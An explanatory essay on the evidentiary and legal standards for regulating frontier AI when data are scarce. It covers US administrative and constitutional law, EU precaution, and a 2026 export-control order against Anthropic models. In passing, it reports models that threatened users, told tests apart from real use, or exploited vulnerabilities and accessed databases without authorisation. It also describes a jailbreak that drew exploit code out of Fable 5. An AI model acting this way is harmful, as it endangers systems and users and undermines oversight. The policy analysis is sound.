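# Evidence for Regulating Frontier AI When Market Data Is Scarce

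## What has to be shown, and why the data are missing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude models. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and hundreds of millions of people use them.

Governments have begun to write rules for these companies. The rules apply to training (how a developer makes a model), deployment (how a finished model reaches its users) or compute (the computing power behind both). Compute is measured in chips or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. On training, the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a set amount, called a compute threshold. On deployment, China makes providers label AI-generated content. On compute, the US Department of Commerce proposed that companies report on their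 models and computing power. In January 2025, President Trump overturned the executive order behind that proposal, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the plan might stall permanently.

Each of these rules needs factual support, which is hard to get because prices, quantities, costs and harms in this industry are mostly private, new or unmeasured.

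### Three claims behind any rule

The case for a rule on frontier AI depends on three claims: a risk claim, that a harm or market failure exists or is likely; an effect claim, that the rule would reduce the harm; and a cost claim, about what the rule would cost firms, users and the public. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true. For example, the danger may be real but the rule may do nothing to reduce it, or the rule may work but its costs may exceed the harm it prevents.

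A simple hypothetical rule would bar developers from releasing a new frontier model until outside testers have examined it for thirty days.

To support the risk claim, a regulator would want a list of past releases, the harms that followed each one, and a way to tell whether the model made the difference, since a fraudster might have succeeded without it. It would also want to know how often developers' own tests miss a dangerous ability. Such evidence is incomplete even for the better-known harms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, found that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remained limited.

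The effect claim needs different data: what outside testers find that the developer missed, whether the developer then fixes it, and whether the harm happens anyway through another company's model. The best evidence would compare releases that went through the thirty days with similar releases that did not. Nobody has such a comparison for an invented rule, and even for current risk management practices, Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence of real-world effectiveness to be limited. They also reported that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Thirty more days of testing might therefore improve safety less than it seems to.

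At least some numbers are available for the cost claim. Anthropic had revenue of about $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. That is roughly $184 million a day, or $5.5 billion over thirty days. A thirty-day wait would probably cost Anthropic far less than that, because its older models would go on selling. Its loss would be the extra revenue the new model would have brought in during its first month, plus the revenue from any customers who left for a competitor and stayed there. Neither amount can be worked out from total revenue. Total revenue also leaves out whatever users would have gained from having the better model a month sooner, which could be larger than the company's own loss. The published figure is therefore a loose ceiling on one firm's lost sales and gives almost no information about the cost to the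 public.

The evidentiary standard is how strong the evidence for each claim must be before a rule may be adopted or upheld. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose half the studies of outside testing find a benefit and half find none. The thirty-day rule falls if the government has the burden of proof, but stands if the developer has to show that release without the wait is safe. When data are scarce, the evidence is usually inconclusive, so the burden of proof can affect the outcome more than the evidence does.

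Fields also differ in what they accept as evidence. In a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani said that health policy may look to the results of randomised trials, while economic policy may accept a macroeconomic forecast. He said that deciding what counts as credible evidence is an immediate challenge for AI.

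### What an established market supplies

A regulator of an older industry starts with observational data, meaning records of what firms and users did in the ordinary course of business. It can use these records to estimate costs, risks and the effects of rules. An electricity regulator can estimate what a price cap would cost from years of metered prices and quantities. An aviation authority can divide accidents by hours flown to get an accident rate. A roads authority that lowers the speed limit on some roads can compare the change in crashes there with the change on roads where the limit stayed the same.

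Very little of this exists for frontier AI, partly because there are so few firms. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework (a document on how the company plans to manage risks from more capable models) in 2025. With a dozen firms, one unusual firm can distort any comparison between those under a rule and those outside it. The observations are also not independent. Applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on the same small number of models, so one flaw can appear in thousands of products at once, and those products should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

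Much of the business also runs on private contracts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers of that size may well pay something other than the list price. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, from a small news site, adds up the company's named compute contracts to about $637 billion, a rough tally that includes multi-year commitments. A regulator studying the compute market would need the terms of such contracts for every large buyer. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, including protecting their intellectual property and the security of their models.

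Companies are selective about what they publish. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft web assistant that sometimes turned aggressive and threatened its users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that had led to it. This selectivity probably makes risks look smaller than they are, though it can also make them look larger, since a company that sells powerful models has a reason to exaggerate their power.

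Public consultation does not obviously fill this gap. US federal agencies generally have to invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI dockets (public files on a proposed rule or a request for information). For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. About half of the cited research consisted of preprints, which had not yet passed peer review.

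Tran and colleagues' result suggests that an agency cannot just open a docket and wait for industry to supply a well-referenced case. It does not show that companies withhold what they know. The business commenters were not all AI developers, and a firm can describe its own data without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports attached as supplements, where a company might put its numbers.

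Data also go out of date before anyone can use them. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times its revenue in the same half of 2025, so a careful cost estimate from mid-2025 would have been wrong by an order of magnitude a year later. Evidence on risk ages too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covered work published before December 2025. By November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that risks once hypothetical had become documented concerns. They cited models that had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

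Some harms are so rare and severe that a clean record gives a regulator little evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues count those successes among the reasons why engineers neglected safety warnings. Yet a craft with a one in ten chance of failing on each flight would still have about a 39% chance of completing nine flights without loss (0.9⁹). Frontier AI presents a similar difficulty, made worse because each new model differs somewhat from the last.

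Finally, the rules are too new to have measurable effects. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025 and was still working out its implementation in November 2026. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act were due to begin only on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of the same name. A before-and-after study with only a few months of data from after a law took effect will not show whether the law prevented a rare event.

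*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the approach that SB 53 follows, drew on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research because there was so little ordinary market evidence.

### What outsiders could not measure in late 2026

Revenue is one of the simplest facts about a company, so OpenAI's revenue is a good test of how much an outsider can learn. Axios (September 2026) relied on unnamed sources for the figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. In October, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion and was projected to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. OpenAI declined to comment. The business probably did not shrink by more than a quarter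 in a month. The two reports may have used different definitions, or somebody may have mistaken a projection for a result, but an outsider cannot tell which.

Until recently the same was true of Anthropic. It published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the close of the offering on 20 November, which made it the first frontier AI company with public shareholders. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that the prospectus confirmed a series of earlier Reuters stories about the company's finances. Leaks can therefore be accurate, but a regulator learns which ones were accurate only afterwards, and only for firms that choose to list.

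Figures prepared for investors can also mislead when they are used to argue that a company cannot afford a new safety duty. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge that arose because the company's rising valuation changed the value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss was $693 million, less than a hundredth of the net loss, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

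Training compute is even harder to observe. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but we can't work out the FLOP used to train any one model from a company-wide bill, because a developer uses its chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers. There appear to be no published estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, meaning those whose developers keep the parameters private. In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions by Casper and colleagues, none fully required developers to document their use of compute, and only the EU did so in part. This gap matters because training compute determines whether a law with a compute threshold applies.

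The automation of AI research raises the same problem with higher stakes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list it among the challenges that California will have to respond to, because AI that fully automated its own development could set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. OpenAI (September 2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Either claim may be correct, but a government that based a rule on one of them would be relying on the regulated company's own assessment.

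### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

Entrenchment is a realistic worry. For example, some laws classify models by the compute used to train them, but developers have learned to improve models by using more compute when the models run, which a training-compute threshold does not count.

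Waiting is also a worse option than it may first seem, because it does not reliably produce evidence. In five years the rules will be old enough to evaluate, but private contracts will still be private and the sample will not include many more firms. Conclusive data on rare disasters would come mainly from a disaster happening. And because the market changes so fast, some of the evidence that arrives will describe models that nobody uses any more.

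How serious either side of the dilemma is depends on the kind of rule. A process rule requires firms to document, report, test or admit auditors, without limiting what they build. A substantive rule limits what may be trained, released or bought. Casper and colleagues give an example from the food industry, where a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to go ahead with process rules, because those rules produce the missing information. People who all favour evidence-based AI policy disagree about how far that argument goes. SB 53 largely follows this logic. It has companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives the state some power to check.

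Some rules are of both kinds. The thirty-day rule is a process rule in that it requires a developer to let testers in, but it also forbids release for a month, which is a substantive limit. If the legislature let the developer release the model during testing, the rule would be purely one of process, and its only costs would be staff time, access and paperwork. The claim about its effect would also be weaker, because a dangerous model could be in public use for weeks before the testers reported.

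## What courts and statutes demand of a regulator

How much evidence a rule like the thirty-day wait needs depends on who adopts it and what it restricts. Congress could pass it with almost no evidence, as long as the rule did not restrict speech. A federal agency would have to explain in writing how it got from its evidence to its decision. An EU institution would need scientific support for the risk, though not conclusive proof. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter, without publishing any technical evidence, and the company switched off its two newest models worldwide in response.

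### Rules made by federal agencies

Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. An agency must invite comments on a proposed rule and answer the important ones, a procedure called notice and comment. Those harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court will set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Judges applying this test ask whether the agency looked at the relevant data and explained how the data connects to its decision, not whether the evidence proves the agency right.

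The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. The government had ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seat belts, but the road safety agency withdrew the order before it took effect. Carmakers had planned to use automatic belts that passengers could detach, and the agency said it could no longer be sure that people would leave them attached. The Court faulted the agency for never considering a requirement for airbags alone. It also found that the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, since an automatic belt works until somebody detaches it and inertia would lead some people to leave it attached. The justices accepted that agencies often have to decide before the data settle a question, but they held that an agency cannot justify a decision simply by reciting "substantial uncertainty."

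Withdrawing a safety rule takes as much explanation as adopting one. Courts review an agency much less strictly if it never starts writing a rule, so in practice uncertainty tends to favour inaction.

Courts defer more to agencies on scientific predictions than on ordinary facts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although no permanent store existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, partly because the Commission had been open about the uncertainty. It said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own expertise "at the frontiers of science". A forecast that the next generation of models will help amateurs make a pathogen looks like that kind of prediction. A court would check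 more closely a finding that developers' tests missed a dangerous ability in three of the last ten releases, because that is an ordinary fact.

*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) is probably the most useful precedent for an agency without data. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had loosened its limits on who may own several local media outlets. A lower court blocked the change because the FCC had poor data on how it would affect ownership by women and minorities. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because the FCC had asked the public for data, received little, admitted the gaps and made a reasonable prediction from what it had. The Court said the APA places no general duty on agencies to conduct or commission their own studies. So an agency that asks AI developers for figures and gets almost none can still go ahead, as long as it says what is missing and addresses the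 evidence it did receive.

A particular statute can require more. Congress requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and capital formation. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, struck down a rule requiring companies to put shareholders' board candidates on the company's own ballot papers. The judges faulted the SEC for neither estimating what companies would spend opposing those candidates nor explaining why it could not. They also thought it had relied on weak studies and discounted contrary ones. Similar wording in a frontier AI statute would make the cost claim much harder to support, because the cost data are private. The wording of such a statute will therefore affect how easily companies can overturn the rules made under it, even if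 the drafters don't realize it.

Suppose Congress had authorised the Commerce Department to adopt the thirty-day rule. The department could justify the rule without a controlled trial of outside testing, but it would have to explain why it expects thirty days to reveal problems that ten days would not. It would also have to explain why it rejected the obvious alternative of allowing release while testing continues, since the seat belt decision was struck down for ignoring an obvious alternative.

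In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still defer to agencies on facts and policy, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency. For AI, the ruling mainly affects agencies that stretch older laws to cover new models, because even strong evidence of danger does not make a rule lawful if the statute does not authorise it.

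Two 2026 rulings on Anthropic show how much a statute's wording determines what the government has to prove. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department (renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration) use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

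In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute defines the risk as one of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports her finding that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that definition. She also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. She tested the claimed danger partly against the government's own behaviour. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* recounts that, days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology, which made little sense if he thought the company might sabotage it. The record also contradicted the department's theory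 that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models in national security systems. A judge needs no data on how often AI suppliers sabotage their customers to ask whether officials acted as though they believed their own risk claim.

A month later the government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Two of the three judges held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation under the act, whatever the motive, so the department did not have to show malice. Most of the proof was Anthropic's own admission that it builds in restrictions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found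 "ample support" for the decision. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with the California result. The government had lost there on largely the same facts, but under a statute that, unlike the 2018 act, required an adversary.

### Laws made by legislatures

Courts ask much less of a legislature than of an agency when a law regulates ordinary business. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), satellite television companies challenged a federal law that required some of them to get a local franchise and exempted others, depending on whether the buildings they served had a common owner. The Supreme Court upheld the law under rational-basis review, which a law survives if any conceivable set of facts would justify it. Legislators may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and the challenger has to rule out every possible justification. Congress could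 therefore cap the size of training runs on little more than a plausible theory, as long as no constitutional right is involved.

Courts apply a stricter test when a law limits speech without regard to its content. A 1992 law made cable companies carry local broadcast channels, because Congress feared that cable operators would otherwise drop them and put the stations out of business. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny. The government had to show that the harm was real rather than conjectural and that the law would reduce it, which amounts to proving both the risk claim and the effect claim. In 1994 the justices found too little evidence in the record and sent the case back. The parties spent about eighteen months gathering evidence on the cable market, and in 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. It required only that Congress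 had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not that those inferences were correct.

Strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a law singles out speech for its content, puts almost all of the burden of proof on the government. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, which the state had defended with psychological studies. The studies showed correlations between violent games and small effects on children's behaviour, but not that the games caused harm. California argued that under *Turner*, legislators could make a prediction from competing studies. The Court answered that *Turner* had applied a lower standard, and that here the state bore the risk of uncertainty. Much of the current evidence on AI harms would not meet the standard applied in *Brown*.

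### When a rule on AI touches speech

Which of these tests applies to a frontier AI law therefore matters a great deal to both sides. Disclosure duties raise the question because the First Amendment also protects people and companies from being forced to speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case on lawyers' advertisements, a government can require a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, and it has to meet only a low standard of proof. A model's training compute or the date of an incident would probably qualify if courts extend that rule beyond advertising.

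Requiring companies to explain their judgments is legally riskier. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a state requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. It held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on contested subjects. A safety framework under SB 53 falls somewhere between the two cases, since it contains both facts about testing and the company's opinions about which risks are serious and how much risk is acceptable. At the end of 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California partly on free-speech grounds over another disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

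A limit on the model itself could raise a First Amendment issue if it restricts source code, weights or outputs. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, is weaker because no one can read them. The case for protecting outputs is stronger because they are usually words or images, and users have an interest in receiving them, but it is unsettled whose speech they are. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

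Laws restricting what people may publish with AI have fared badly in court. In August 2025 a federal judge in California struck down AB 2839, which banned certain deceptive AI-made content about elections, because it restricted political speech based on its content and the state had less restrictive options. A cap on training compute would be much easier to defend because it applies regardless of what the model writes. A ban on releasing models that can give instructions for a weapon is harder to classify. Its purpose is to stop a dangerous capability, but it applies to a model based on what information the model can express, and a court could see that as regulation of content.

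Courts apply these tests less strictly when national security is at stake. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's prediction that China might exploit users' data, even though the companies argued that China had not done so. Courts could treat a frontier AI law similarly if Congress justified it by the conduct of a foreign adversary. A law based on misinformation or harm to children would have to meet the standard in *Brown*.

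Free-speech law also constrains how officials use powers they validly hold. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Judge Lin found Anthropic's public criticism was a "substantial motivating factor" in the supply chain designation. She also found that the department had misunderstood how the technology works, and that Anthropic could have corrected the mistake if it had received notice. This is a practical reason to hear the company first, since when the regulated firm holds most of the information, its objections are among the easiest evidence to obtain.

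### Precaution and proportionality in EU law

The precautionary principle in EU law allows regulators to act before the evidence is complete. *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council*, T-13/99, decided by the EU's Court of First Instance in 2002, sets out the principle's limits most fully. Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned this use, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the data did not justify a ban. Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, challenged the ban in court.

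The court upheld the ban. It held that the institutions need not wait until science has fully demonstrated a risk or until somebody has been harmed. But they cannot act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that no science supports. The data available at the time of the decision must adequately support the existence of the risk. They must also get a scientific assessment that is as thorough as the circumstances allow. They can depart from their advisers' opinion, as the Council did, if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

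Some frontier AI risks would meet this standard fairly easily. A regulator who fears that models will help attackers break into computer systems can cite incidents in which models have already exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities. There is less evidence that a future model will escape human control. It consists of laboratory results and theoretical arguments, and experts disagree about how far either applies to real systems. A court might well accept this evidence, because *Pfizer* requires scientific support but not consensus. It would be less likely to accept a bare statement that nobody can rule the risk out.

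Even when a risk is adequately supported, the response to it must satisfy the principle of proportionality. A measure has to be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose burdens out of proportion to the benefit. If two measures would work equally well, the institution has to choose the less onerous one. The *Pfizer* court treated a comparison of costs and benefits as one form of the proportionality test. Judges still leave the EU legislature wide discretion on complex technical questions and usually intervene only when its choice is manifestly inappropriate. A developer's best argument against the thirty-day rule in Luxembourg, as in Washington, would probably be that testing during a limited release would give nearly the same protection at less cost.

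### Does international law oblige states to regulate?

*Pfizer* sets out when a government may act on incomplete evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states must act on such evidence by regulating AI development. It starts from the premise that experts disagree about the probability that AI will cause human extinction but generally agree that it is above zero. The paper argues that the right to life, which human rights treaties protect, creates a duty to act, and that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty cannot excuse inaction against a threat this large.

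The argument has some merit. Human rights bodies read the right to life as requiring governments to protect people from foreseeable dangers, including ones that private companies create. Letting states wait for certainty would also make no sense when the danger is extinction, since nobody would be left to act on the evidence.

But a probability above zero is a weak premise, because it is roughly what the *Pfizer* court called purely hypothetical, and almost any technology would meet that standard. Druzin and colleagues cite surveys of AI researchers, including one in which over a third said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is stronger evidence than a bare possibility, but it only shows what researchers believe and doesn't describe a mechanism that a court could examine.

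The argument also depends on the principle having a more settled legal status than it does. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, provides that lack of full scientific certainty shall not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental damage. This rules out one reason for delay but does not create a general duty to act. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether precaution had become part of general international law, and in 2011 an international seabed tribunal found only a "trend" toward that status. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope.

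A closer precedent for a duty to regulate came in 2024, when the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated its citizens' rights by doing too little about climate change. The court relied heavily on the findings of the UN's climate panel, and Druzin and colleagues concede that there is no comparable consensus on existential risk from AI. The ruling also let the government choose its own measures, so a similar ruling on AI would not settle whether a state must adopt a compute cap, a testing rule or an incident register. For now, the argument for such a duty works better as a reason for states not to use uncertainty as an excuse than as an enforceable legal claim.

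### Why export controls escape ordinary review

Export controls restrict what leaves the country and also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreigner inside the United States receives controlled technology. Congress has largely exempted these controls from the APA, the statute applied in *State Farm*. The APA itself exempts foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 excludes most action under it from the APA's rulemaking procedures and judicial review. These exemptions are understandable, because notice of a coming ban would give buyers time to stock up and the evidence may come from spies.

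A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its legal powers, but both claims are hard to win. FedEx raised both in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), a challenge to rules that could make a carrier liable for the contents of its customers' parcels. It lost there and again on appeal in 2022. To win an *ultra vires* claim, a company generally has to show that the agency plainly broke a clear command in the statute, not just that its explanation was weak or its evidence thin.

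The exemption depends on the statute. Weapons exports fall under a different law, the Arms Export Control Act. In *Order Invalidating July 27, 2018, Temporary Modification and Letter*, a federal court in Washington State used the APA to undo a decision that had loosened controls by allowing people to post gun design files online. The plaintiffs wanted the controls restored.

Courts often don't decide the legal question because the government drops the restriction first. An arms exporter asked the D.C. Circuit to decide whether the APA covers refusals of arms export licences, but the State Department ended its policy of refusing that company before the court ruled. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot, since no live dispute remained, and vacated the lower court's judgment. The government made a similar argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State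 et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), after it had stopped regulating the export of files for 3D-printed guns under the arms rules.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a control on a single company by sending it an unpublished "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China, often before it issues a public rule.

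### The June 2026 action against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Late on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

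#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

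Neither power fits the facts easily. Anthropic did not send its models abroad. Customers use them over the internet, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote access to software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. A concern about military intelligence in a handful of countries also does not obviously support a licence requirement for a user in Canada.

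The emerging-technology section raises a further difficulty because it provides for controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with notice and comment. In that process, the government must consider what foreign countries are developing and how effective a control would be, so Congress did ask for evidence about effects. The section expressly allows interim controls by letter, but it ties them to technologies identified in this way. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the action had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He was describing the rules for is-informed letters, which may not satisfy the identification requirement. After *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to accept Commerce's view on whether they do.

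#### The evidence

Lutnick told Anthropic what he feared but did not explain why he thought it likely. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, describes the letter as giving no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws it cited. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards.

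Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which appeared on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

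If those results are right, they greatly weaken the case for the order as a response to the Amazon report. A Chinese intelligence officer could have done the same work with a Chinese model, so cutting off Fable 5 would have prevented very little. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The tests also cover only what the Amazon researchers extracted. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Officials may reasonably have worried that one successful bypass would lead to a broader one. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, although it expected someone to find one eventually.

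The government never published its case for the decision. Kessler told the committee that it rested on an evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release a few days before the letter. CAISI may have learned something new between the approval and the letter, or it may have judged the safeguards strong but still not strong enough, and outsiders can't tell without seeing its evaluation.

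The public record would probably have been too weak for ordinary APA review. Commerce would have had to explain why the order covered every foreigner when it feared a few governments, and why it did not first ask Anthropic to block the reported technique. It would also have had to address the evidence that other models could do the same things. A court would also have seen the confidential record, which might have contained better answers. Mayer Brown, which criticizes the order's scope, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear about military intelligence some factual basis. If officials were right about the danger, the urgency was real, because a notice-and-comment rule takes months and the model had been public for three days.

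#### How it ended

Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June so that trusted US organisations could use Mythos 5, and it withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. The main change by then was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

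Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Its announcement added earlier access for government testers and computing power for their research. A process rule would contain duties like these, but Commerce got them from one company through negotiation, and it reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls this "presidential regulation", a term from the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary rule. Anthropic had said in June that the government should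 be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear technical grounds.

The only known legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a US customer that had built its product on Fable 5. It filed suit in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case within days of the order's withdrawal (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026), so the court never ruled on whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they stay out of the voluntary testing scheme that President Trump had set up ten days before the letter.

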